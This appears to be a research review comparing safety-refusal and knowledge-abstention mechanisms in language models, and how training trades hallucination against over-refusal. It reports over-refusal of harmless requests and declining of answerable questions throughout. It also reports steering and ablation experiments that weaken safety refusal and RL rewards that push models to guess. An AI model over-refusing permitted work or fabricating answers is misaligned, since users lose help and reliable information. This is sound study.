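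The study started with 600 pairs of requests and kept 213 complete groups, in which all six models declined both requests and answered both controls. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of declining. Each direction is the average shift from the controls to the matching requests that the model should decline. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the layers. Cosines were similar in two newer models (0.78 and 0.72) and in a second set of 125 groups (0.76).

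Son and colleagues also calculated a common direction halfway between the two. Each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on it, which they take as evidence that the shared part dominates. But this number follows directly from the cosine. If two directions of length 1 have cosine c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c), and the projection of either one on the halfway direction is

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

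Even two unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, each have a projection of 0.71 onto the direction halfway between them. The squared cosine, c², is more informative. It is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other.

| Cosine | Projection on the halfway direction | Share of one direction along the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.049 | 0.72 | 0.2% |
| 0.19 | 0.77 | 4% |
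| 0.70 | 0.92 | 49% |
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 62% |

The cosine of 0.19 in Qwen3-4B is small but well outside the ±0.02 expected by chance. The chance spread is about 1/√d in d dimensions, so even Aaliyan's mean of 0.049 for Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, is about three times that spread. However, random directions are a weak baseline, because directions computed from real prompts often share differences in topic and format.

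Du and Hu show how large this effect can be. In one of their 22 tests, the cosine between the directions for impossible problems and safety refusal reached 0.78, about as high as any in Son and colleagues' study. On average, about 81% of the cosine's size came from dimensions that carry features such as topic and format. When they removed those dimensions from the impossibility direction, no cosine exceeded 0.13.

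Cosines also depend on how researchers compute the directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei compared the difference in means between abstentions and wrong answers with the direction a probe learned from the same activations. The two were 63° apart, a cosine of 0.45, although both were meant to capture the same distinction. The difference in means partly followed an axis along which the wrong answers also varied among themselves.

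### Why the cosines disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the results also conflict within a single model. In Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues found a peak cosine of 0.71, while Aaliyan found an average of 0.12. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the difference, but Aaliyan's highest cosine in Llama was still only 0.18, and Son and colleagues' cosines stayed high after their peak. Token position doesn't explain why Son and colleagues' result differs from Itai and colleagues', because both teams used the last token of the prompt. However, Itai and colleagues compared directions from layers two apart, which may have lowered their cosine somewhat.

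Random variation between prompt samples is also unlikely to matter much. When Joad and colleagues computed directions from different samples of the same kind of request, the average cosine similarity between them was above 0.95 for every kind.

Selecting prompts by the models' behaviour could raise the cosine. Every model in Son and colleagues' study declined every request and answered every control, so any internal sign of an upcoming decline is as strong as possible in both directions. But Aaliyan's Llama model abstained 82% of the time and refused harmful requests 98% of the time before any intervention. If the prompts used to compute the directions led to similar rates, most of that sign should have been present in Aaliyan's directions too.

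The remaining explanation is the content of the prompts, which could distort the results either way. Itai and colleagues matched the two prompts within each pair, but they didn't match the abstention pairs to the safety pairs. The abstention pairs are factual questions, such as who wrote a real or invented novel, and the safety pairs are instructions, such as to write a tutorial on picking a lock or on drafting a meal plan. The two directions therefore come from different contexts, which could make them less alike for reasons unrelated to declining.

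Son and colleagues avoided this by using the same template for all four requests, but their controls may create a different problem. The instructions for writing controls recommend public institutions and the user's own records for both kinds of request. In the phone-number example, both shifts replace an office with an individual. If many groups follow this pattern, both directions contain the difference between offices and individuals, which raises the cosine between them even if the model's reasons for declining are unrelated.

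Son and colleagues concluded that shared templates didn't explain their result, because the activations for the two controls were more alike than those for the two declined requests. But the controls would also be more alike if they tended to be about the same kinds of target. They also swapped the labels "knowledge" and "safety" at random within groups. This test can't show that the alignment is greater than chance, because swapping puts both kinds of request into both averages, which brings the averages closer together. A better baseline would use groups in which the target changes from an office to an individual but the model answers every request.

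### A shared set of controls can create a cosine of 0.5

Joad and colleagues' results show that controls can strongly affect the geometry. They studied eleven kinds of request that a model should decline, drawn from four datasets. Four are unrelated to safety: requests that treat the model as a human, incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer, and requests that need abilities the model lacks. None consists specifically of questions about facts the model never learned, so the study is only indirect evidence about abstention.

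For three of the four datasets, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless prompts from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. Suppose A and C are the means for two kinds of request and B is the mean for the harmless prompts. If the three are at right angles and have length 1, the two directions have the cosine

cos = (A − B) · (C − B) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The numerator is 1 because B appears in both directions. A cosine of 0.5 is in the middle of the typical range that Joad and colleagues report, yet in this example the two kinds of request share only their controls.

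The full set of cosines for Gemma 2 9B shows that they depend heavily on the source of the prompts. The table compares the safety-related directions with the four non-safety directions, which all come from the CoCoNot dataset.

| Source of the safety-related prompts | Source of the harmless prompts | Cosines with the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.13 to 0.31 |
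| SorryBench (four kinds) | WildGuardMix | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.55 to 0.72 |

The cosines are close to those of Aaliyan and of Itai and colleagues when both halves of the safety contrast come from the same dataset, and they approach Son and colleagues' range when the safety prompts come from the same dataset as the non-safety prompts. Real differences between the safety prompts may explain some of this change, but the pattern suggests that the higher cosines partly reflect the datasets. The lower cosines are probably closer to how much the mechanisms behind the two kinds of declining overlap, although only Son and colleagues matched the prompts across both kinds.

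### A probe for harmful requests also works on unknown ones

Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of declining and tested them on the other. Probes trained to separate harmful requests from their controls also separated unknown-target requests from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on unknown-target requests and tested on harmful ones were only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The same asymmetry appeared in all six models, in the two newer ones and in the second set of prompts.

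They infer that safety refusal relies more heavily on the common component, but the asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Unknown-target requests usually contain an unfamiliar name, so a probe can score about 95% by detecting unfamiliarity, without using any sign that the model is about to decline. Unfamiliarity helps little with harmful requests, which may involve real people or ordinary objects. These requests range from tracking someone's location to cheating in exams, so a probe for them has to detect something more general. In Llama 3 8B, the safety probe was more accurate on unknown-target requests (85%) than on new harmful ones (82%).

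The scoring may also exaggerate the asymmetry. A probe could give harmful requests higher scores than their controls and still misclassify many of them if its threshold was in the wrong place. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have avoided this problem.

We would expect this pattern if separate signals for missing knowledge and harm fed a shared decision to decline. But the asymmetry begins in the early layers, probably before the model has selected a reply. In those layers, at least, the safety probe may be detecting the content of the prompts, such as whether they concern offices or individuals.

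### Changing one behaviour and measuring the other

Aaliyan's strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. In the setting that weakened safety refusal most, the model refused 16% of harmful requests instead of 98%. If abstention had depended equally on whatever this intervention disabled, it should have fallen to about

82% × 16/98 ≈ 13%

After the intervention disabled the component, the abstention rate rose from 82% to 88%, which could be due to chance. So abstention in this model doesn't depend on that component.

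The opposite test, removing the abstention direction, is less informative. It had only a weak effect, although a probe separated the two sets of questions perfectly. The direction therefore indicates whether the model has the knowledge, but abstention depends little on it. Che and Li similarly found that removing the familiarity signal at the name's last token hardly reduced abstention in the same model. The small angle-based overlap between Aaliyan's two directions is therefore stronger evidence about the signals for missing knowledge and harm than about whether the decision to decline is shared.

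Itai and colleagues did find that intervening on one behaviour in Qwen3-4B could affect the other. When they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model originally wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character. After they subtracted the safety-refusal direction, the model hallucinated that Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist, played the part.

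They also computed a direction for ambiguous questions. Steering along it affected abstention on unknown names but not safety refusal. Steering along either the missing-knowledge or the safety direction affected both other behaviours. This broadly matches the cosine similarities between the directions, which were 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety, though the effects are larger than one might expect from such small values.

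Directions at right angles in a model's activation space needn't be independent. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed this for safety refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, and also found several independent directions that control it. Later layers can combine information from different directions, so changing one can alter the effect of another.

For example, suppose missing knowledge and harm lie on two axes at right angles, and the model declines when their values add up to more than 3. A question about who wrote an invented novel has a missing-knowledge value of 4 and a harm value of 0, so the model declines. Lowering the harm value to −2 reduces the total to 2, and the model makes up an author, even though the missing-knowledge value is still 4. Setting the harm value to 0 would have no effect, because it was already 0.

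This could reconcile the two studies. Aaliyan may have removed a signal that is barely present in factual questions, while Itai and colleagues may have pushed the same kind of signal below its normal range for factual questions. If so, refusal and abstention could share the decision stage even though abstention persisted after Aaliyan's intervention.

Overlap between the directions could also explain the cross-effect. With a cosine of 0.19, a push along the safety direction moves the activation about a fifth as far along the missing-knowledge direction. Itai and colleagues found that even small pushes along their directions had noticeable effects, so this smaller movement might be enough to change abstention. They could test this by pushing along the missing-knowledge direction alone, a fifth as hard. If abstention fell just as much, the cross-effect wouldn't require a shared decision.

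### Eleven directions and one trade-off

Joad and colleagues make the strongest case for a shared decision. They steered three models along all eleven directions, using 200 test prompts, half of which the models should decline. In their main comparison, Gemma declined at least 92% of each half, whichever direction they used. This result is weak evidence by itself, because a model that declines nearly everything no longer distinguishes between the prompts.

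Weaker steering is more informative. The table shows results for six of the directions in Gemma. The first percentage is the share of prompts the model declined among those it should decline, and the second is the share it declined among harmless prompts.

| Direction | Moderate push | Double the push |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| No determinate answer | 96% / 40% | 98% / 71% |
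| Needs missing abilities | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Incomplete request | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |
| Hate speech | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Help with crime | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |

Three of the four non-safety directions reach roughly the same balance between wanted and unwanted refusals as the safety directions, but they must be applied about twice as strongly. The fourth, the incomplete-request direction, makes the model decline fewer harmless prompts. Overall, a direction computed from one reason for declining can make the model decline for quite different reasons, and the model declines harmless prompts at a similar rate.

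When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model also declined fewer prompts for non-safety reasons. It had declined all 47 test prompts of each non-safety kind before the change, but declined only 34% to 45% of them afterwards. It declined almost none of the prompts about hate speech or crime. Joad and colleagues emphasise the non-safety declines that remained, which suggest that these kinds of declining rely partly on their own mechanisms. But more than half of the non-safety declines disappeared, which is hard to explain if the mechanisms are separate. In Aaliyan's Llama model, by contrast, abstention survived. The difference may be due to the model, or to the fact that Joad and colleagues didn't test factual ignorance.

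It is weaker evidence when removing a direction has little or no effect. In another test on Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions turned at most 14% of the model's refusals into answers, even though many of those refusals were of similar kinds. A direction that works well for steering may therefore do little when removed, so if removing it doesn't change another behaviour, that doesn't prove the two are separate.

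Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine what the eleven directions might have in common. For each kind of request, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on prompts the model declined than on harmless ones it answered. Directions built from the top ten features in each list generally raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the original directions did. When they extended the lists to 1,000 features, 878 to 893 appeared in all eleven, depending on the layer. They call these features a shared core, but the overlap may be inflated. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between the two sets of prompts, ties fill the remaining places, and the same tied features could appear in every list. Reusing harmless prompts as controls across comparisons could also put the same features into several lists.

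### When the reason enters the reply

Son and colleagues propose a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the model decides to decline before its late layers specify the reason. The model must have registered some reason before it commits, so "specify" can only refer to how that reason comes to appear in the reply.

They support this account by subtracting the common direction from each direction and comparing what remains. They take the remainder of the abstention direction in the final layer as a reference, then measure how far the shifts in every layer point along it. Both shifts stay near zero for most of the model and separate sharply at the end, where abstention becomes positive and safety refusal negative.

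Much of this result follows from the calculation. For directions a and b of length 1, subtracting the halfway direction's contribution leaves

remainder of a = (a − b) / 2

remainder of b = (b − a) / 2

The two remainders are exact opposites, so one value at the final layer must be positive and the other negative. Activations also usually grow longer in later layers, which makes any difference between them look larger. Son and colleagues also found a late separation with other reference layers, but that check doesn't correct for the growth in length.

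Another of their results fits poorly with a sharp late separation. A probe trained to distinguish unknown-target requests from harmful ones beat a shuffled-label control by only about 0.11 in AUROC, while a probe for whether the model would decline beat its control by about 0.45. They report this pattern in all layers, including the last ones, where a sharp separation should have made the reason for declining much easier to read.

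The vocabulary linked to the directions gives clearer support. In the final layer of the tuned Llama model, the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" and disfavours "yes" and "sure". Where the two directions differ, abstention favours words such as "Based" and "presently", while safety refusal favours "illegal" and "privacy". In one example with matched prompts, steering along the part specific to abstention made a reply sound more like an admission of ignorance, while steering along the part specific to safety refusal made it sound more like a safety warning.

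Joad and colleagues measured this effect on 25 harmful prompts that each model normally refused. They steered the model along each direction, and another language model classified the reasons in its replies. In Gemma, directions from requests that needed abilities the model lacked made it cite its own limitations every time. Directions from incomplete requests made it say that the request was unclear in 76% of its replies. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it couldn't understand the question.

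The explanation a model gives for declining may not match the reason it declined. The effect was less consistent in the other models. For example, directions from requests that treat the model as human mostly produced safety explanations in Qwen, but always produced statements about the model's limitations in Gemma.

### The order of training

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned each of their three original models on abstention, on safety refusal, or on both in sequence. The safety training taught the models to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The researchers measured over-refusal on harmless requests from XSTest and accuracy on TriviaQA.

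| Training | Harmless requests refused: Llama / Qwen / Gemma | Trivia questions answered correctly: Llama / Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 26% / 35% / 83% | 63% / 45% / 68% |
| Abstention only | 60% / 55% / 69% | 52% / 44% / 53% |
| Safety only | 12% / 20% / 80% | 49% / 39% / 45% |
| Abstention, then safety | 15% / 18% / 32% | 57% / 45% / 67% |
| Safety, then abstention | 75% / 66% / 84% | 42% / 41% / 44% |

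Abstention training followed by safety training gave the best balance in all three models. The reverse order produced far more over-refusal, fewer correct answers and lower general ability. It reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63% to 47%, while the first order reduced it only to 62%.

Safety training alone reduced Llama's over-refusal to 12%, and the abstention training that followed raised it to 75%. This counts against Son and colleagues' suggestion that safety training suppresses answers broadly when it comes first. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence, so safety training can correct the over-refusal that abstention training causes only if it comes afterward.

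Each kind of training also affected the other behaviour. Abstention training more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and raised it by 20 percentage points in Qwen, although it lowered Gemma's very high starting rate. Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions, from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma. A shared decision stage would produce such increases, but fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it could have made declining more likely in general without changing one particular mechanism.

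### Which stage the two behaviours share

The evidence favours separate signals for missing knowledge and harm. Probes for unknown targets hardly work on harmful requests, and most of the better-controlled cosine similarities between the two signals are low. Du and Hu found a similarly small overlap between the signals for harm and impossible problems in base models, before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raised the cosine similarity by only 0.04 on average across six pairs of models.

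The decision to decline is probably partly shared, at least in some models. The supporting evidence is that steering can turn one kind of declining into another and that safety probes transfer to unknown targets. Aaliyan's result is the main evidence against sharing, and it makes complete sharing unlikely in Llama 3.1 8B. The wording also seems partly shared, since the apologies are similar but the explanations differ.

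A better test of the decision would keep the reason for declining constant. Most of the directions above come from comparing requests that the model should decline with different requests that it should answer, so they mix the reason with the decision. Researchers could instead use only questions about invented names, and subtract the mean activation before hallucinations from the mean before abstentions. They could then use only harmful requests, and subtract the mean for those the model answered from the mean for those it refused. If the model uses the same decision stage for both, the two directions should be similar.

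Du and Hu compared replies to impossible problems in which the model noticed the impossibility with replies in which it answered anyway. The direction separating these replies had a cosine of 0.40 with their direction for detecting impossibility, but only 0.08 with their safety direction. This counts against a shared decision, but the evidence is limited. They derived the safety direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the models almost never used ordinary refusal language for impossible problems. Noticing that an expression is undefined may also be closer to answering correctly than to saying "I don't know".

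The next step would be to swap the decision signals between the two kinds of request in one model, keeping their values within the model's normal range. Gemma 2 9B would suit this test because its published cosines conflict sharply. If the decision is shared, copying the signal from a refused harmful request into a question about an invented novel should make the model abstain where it would otherwise answer. Likewise, copying the signal from an answered request into a question on which the model abstains should make it invent an author. Researchers would need to judge the complete replies, not just the opening words.

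## Does training against fabrication make models decline too much, or the reverse?

Training can make a model hallucinate more or decline too often. Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" usually reduces hallucinations but makes it decline more questions it could have answered, while rewarding it only for correct answers tends to increase hallucinations. A few methods have reduced one error with almost no increase in the other. The result depends on whether training changes how readily the model declines or how well its internal signal separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

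### Moving the threshold or sharpening the signal

Suppose a model assigns every question a familiarity score and answers only when the score is above a threshold. It gets 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 600. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1.5 for the known questions and 0 for the 400 unknown ones.

With the threshold at 0, half of the unknown questions score above it, so the model hallucinates 200 times. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean score for known questions. About 6.7% of a normal distribution falls below that point, so the model declines about 40 questions it could have answered.

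| | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Abstentions | Over-abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 560 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Threshold at 1 | 415 | 63 | 337 | 185 |
| Threshold at 1, known mean at 2.5 | 560 | 63 | 337 | 40 |

Raising the threshold to 1 prevents 137 hallucinations but adds 145 over-abstentions. In the last row, known questions also have higher scores, so their scores overlap less with those of unknown questions. The model then hallucinates as rarely as in the second row and over-abstains as rarely as in the first. Only a sharper signal like this can reduce both errors at once.

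The number of over-abstentions added by raising the threshold depends on where it starts. Moving it from −1 to 0 also prevents 137 hallucinations but adds only 36 over-abstentions, because few known questions score that low. A model that hardly ever declines can therefore reduce hallucinations at first with few added over-abstentions.

Many papers report accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer. In the example, this rises from 74% to 87% when only the threshold moves, and to 90% when the signal sharpens as well, so a rise in this number doesn't show which change occurred. But the calculation also works backwards. If we know what share of the known and unknown questions a model answers, then

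separation = z(share of known answered) − z(share of unknown answered)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold is −z(share of unknown answered). In the second row, the model answers 69% of the known questions and 16% of the unknown ones, which gives the expected separation of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 and threshold of 1.

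This is a useful way to compare training methods, although real scores may not follow bell curves and a model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The usual way to train abstention is refusal-aware fine-tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced under that name. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the key.
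2. Keep the correct answer for each question it got right, and substitute "I don't know" for each question it got wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.

The main version of R-Tuning instead kept the correct answer in every case and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had got the question right. Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones and doesn't depend on choosing a confidence cutoff. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 on familiar subjects from MMLU, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar subjects from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it scored 77.3, compared with 64.1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on the ParaRel test with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision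 also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains may not come entirely from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

Later work mostly trained models to answer "I don't know" instead, which often makes them decline too much, a problem the papers call "over-refusal". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations for it in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, and cite an experiment in which this training cut a model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%.

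One reason training against fabrication can make models decline too much is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model may know the capital of one small island state but not that of its neighbour, even though its activations for the two questions are almost the same. Training it to decline the second question then makes it more likely to decline the first.

The other explanation is that labels go out of date, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions that it already answered well. This raised the probability of the correct option on up to 69% of the questions where that probability had been below one half. But even a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 counts towards this figure, so far fewer questions may have become answerable. In a similar test on TriviaQA, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose on only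 12% to 23% of the questions.

### Why lessons in declining spread to known questions

A follow-up by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, measured this spread directly. When a model trains on an example, its weights change according to the example's gradient, a vector that describes how the error on that example depends on each weight. The effect on the error for any other example is roughly

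influence = learning rate × (gradient of the training example · gradient of the other example)

Suppose a question labelled "I don't know" has the gradient (2, 1), and the average gradient is (1, 1) for declining other unknown questions and (1, 0) for declining known ones. The dot products give influences of 3 and 2 times the learning rate. Training on this example therefore makes the model more likely to decline unknown questions, but it also makes the model more likely to decline known ones, with two thirds as much effect.

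In tests on MMLU with two Llama models, the training examples that did most to make the model decline unknown questions were usually also the ones that did most to make it decline known questions. The two influences had a correlation of 0.886 across the training examples. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it.

### What the corrections achieved

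The 2024 study proposed a correction called CRaFT, which discards wrongly answered questions on which the model improves during the brief initial training. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. GRAIT selects the unknown questions that most influence other unknown ones, then gives more weight to those that affect unknown questions more than known ones.

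The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly, and as unknown otherwise.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Threshold | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | – | – |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
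| Simple refusal-aware fine-tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Simple fine-tuning sharpened the signal, achieving about twice the separation of the instruction alone. It prevented a third of the wrong answers while reducing correct ones by only three percentage points. The corrections mostly raised the threshold for answering. Compared with simple fine-tuning, GRAIT reduced wrong answers by another 14.7 points and correct ones by another 13.5. Both corrections were designed to reduce over-abstention, but on this test they increased it.

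These estimates are rough because MMLU is multiple choice, so some of the "known" questions are lucky guesses, and because fine-tuning can change what the model knows. The same model shows a similar pattern on ARC-c, a set of science questions it wasn't trained on. The separations there are 1.2 for simple fine-tuning, 1.0 for CRaFT and 1.3 for GRAIT, while the threshold rises by more than one.

The studies report the corrections as improvements because they use a combined measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. It works out as

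score = correct − wrong × (original correct / original wrong)

For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a wrong answer therefore loses about as many points as two correct answers gain. A model that declines at random scores zero, which is a sensible baseline. But changing only the threshold can raise the score. In the example with 1,000 questions, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases the score from 26 to 32, even though over-abstentions more than quadruple.

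The clearest success is Llama 2 7B on ARC-c. The original model got 53.9% of questions right and 46.0% wrong. After GRAIT, it got 55.2% right and only 26.5% wrong. Wrong answers fell by more than 40% with no net loss of correct ones, which raising the threshold alone couldn't achieve.

Open-ended questions were harder. On TriviaQA, simple fine-tuning in the 2024 study reduced Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from 33.2% to 13.2%, but its correct answers also fell, from 66.8% to 45.4%. CRaFT reduced wrong answers to 10.9% and correct ones to 43.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries that the model didn't train on, CRaFT reduced correct answers from 40.3% to 19.0% and wrong ones from 59.7% to 27.5%. Both fell by slightly more than half, as they would if the model had declined questions at random. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model's knowledge or its way of answering, since ordinary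 fine-tuning reduced its correct answers on this test to 21.0%.

The choice of training examples had a large effect. All of these methods trained on four unknown questions for every known one, although Llama 3 8B could answer two thirds of MMLU, and this imbalance may favour declining. In GRAIT, using random known questions instead of those the model answered most accurately raised correct answers from 50.4% to 61.4%, but also raised wrong ones from 6.9% to 20.5%. The separation fell from 1.5 to 1.1, so training on clear cases seems to have made the model better at distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't, as well as raising its threshold for answering.

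CRaFT trains the model to decline only the unknown questions on which it is least certain, so it leaves out errors that the model makes confidently. Cheang and colleagues found that abstention training on other errors carries over poorly to associated hallucinations, which are the hardest errors to detect, so CRaFT may help least with those.

### The factuality stage of Llama 3

Meta used a related method at a much larger scale when it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that this stage of training should make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta took passages from the model's own training text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. The model then answered each question several times without the passage. Llama 3 was also used to check the answers against the passage and rate how informative they were. Where the answers were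 consistently informative and wrong, Meta generated a refusal for the model to learn from.

The word "consistently" matters because a question that a model gets right in some attempts and wrong in others is near its knowledge boundary, and teaching the model to decline such questions is most likely to cause over-abstention. Meta's rule assigns refusals only to questions well beyond the boundary. It also covers confident errors, which CRaFT leaves out, although Meta's report doesn't isolate the effect of this stage on fabrication or over-abstention.

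### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning can instead make models fabricate more. Most question-and-answer datasets include some facts that the model never learned, and the model has to answer every question. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the proportion of such facts in the training data. Models learned the new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew, but their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new ones.

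*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises an explanation that Katie Kang and colleagues suggested in 2024. When a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, its reply resembles the replies it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If those replies stated specific facts, the model makes up a specific answer, but if they were "I don't know", it abstains. On this account, the fine-tuning data determines whether the model hallucinates or abstains on the same kind of input.

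The baselines in the CRaFT study fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 random TriviaQA questions with their correct answers. On new TriviaQA questions, the model's correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0% and its wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. The model therefore lost some of its knowledge or its ability to use it. R-Tuning's "I am unsure" version carries a similar risk in principle, because it also trains the model to state facts it got wrong.

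### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning can further encourage guessing. The usual method for training reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a problem with a checkable answer, and 0 otherwise. Declining never earns a higher expected reward than guessing, because "I don't know" always gets 0, while an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01.

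In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of maths word problems, before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer.

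They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and gave a reward of 1 for declining these.

| Model | Unanswerable UMWP problems declined: standard / with 10% | GSM8K accuracy: standard / with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 90% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 90% / 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 83% / 79% |
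| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 80% / 80% |

The three larger models gave far fewer unsupported answers and lost only two to five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary word problems, a much better trade-off than in most of the fine-tuning results. On harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the two larger Qwen models lost seven and eight points. The smallest model needed more examples, and declined about 90% of unanswerable problems once they made up 30% of its training. When they made up 50%, average accuracy across the answerable tests fell by about ten points in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama. Song and colleagues don't say how much of these losses came from declining and how much from wrong answers.

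This success is narrower than it seems, because the reward targets missing information rather than missing knowledge. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p the probability that the model would solve it if it is answerable. Then

expected reward for declining = u

expected reward for answering = (1 − u) × p

If u is 0.5 and p is 0.6, declining is worth 0.5 and answering only 0.3. But if a problem is clearly complete and just too hard, u is 0, so guessing is still better however small p is. A model that followed this reward perfectly would learn to notice when a number is missing, but not to decline when it simply doesn't know the answer.

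Training on maths also made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Qwen2.5-7B went from declining 1% of them to 94%, and its instruction-tuned version went from 9% to 99%. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to recognise the limits of one's knowledge. However, they tested answerable questions only in maths. A model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would get the same scores on SelfAware.

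The training data could also cause some over-abstention. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote the unanswerable versions, and only about 87% of those in a manually checked sample were valid. However, the scoring can undercount abstentions because it recognises only the exact reply "I don't know". A model that explained why a problem had no solution would count as hallucinating.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, come closer to rewarding abstention for missing knowledge. They have the model attempt each question several times and reward "I don't know" when none of the attempts is correct. Their measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72% from the original models' level, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average. This looks like a good result, though the share of questions answered doesn't show how many of the declined ones the model could have got right. *Rewarding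 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the reward for abstaining directly controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination, as moving a threshold would.

### Abstention after reasoning training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same problem appears in widely used models. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones that have no known answer, rest on false premises, leave out necessary details or ask about events after the model's training. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and mainly measured how often each one abstained on unanswerable questions. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

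The most direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and then training on pairs of better and worse replies, mostly increased abstention. However, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, mostly reduced abstention. *KARL* (2026) similarly concludes from other work that standard rewards of this kind tend to increase confidence and reduce abstention.

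They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions. Both had learned from reasoning written by other models rather than through their own reinforcement learning. So the fall isn't specific to one training method, and imitating a confident problem solver may be enough to cause it.

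When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports in its title a gain from the opposite approach.

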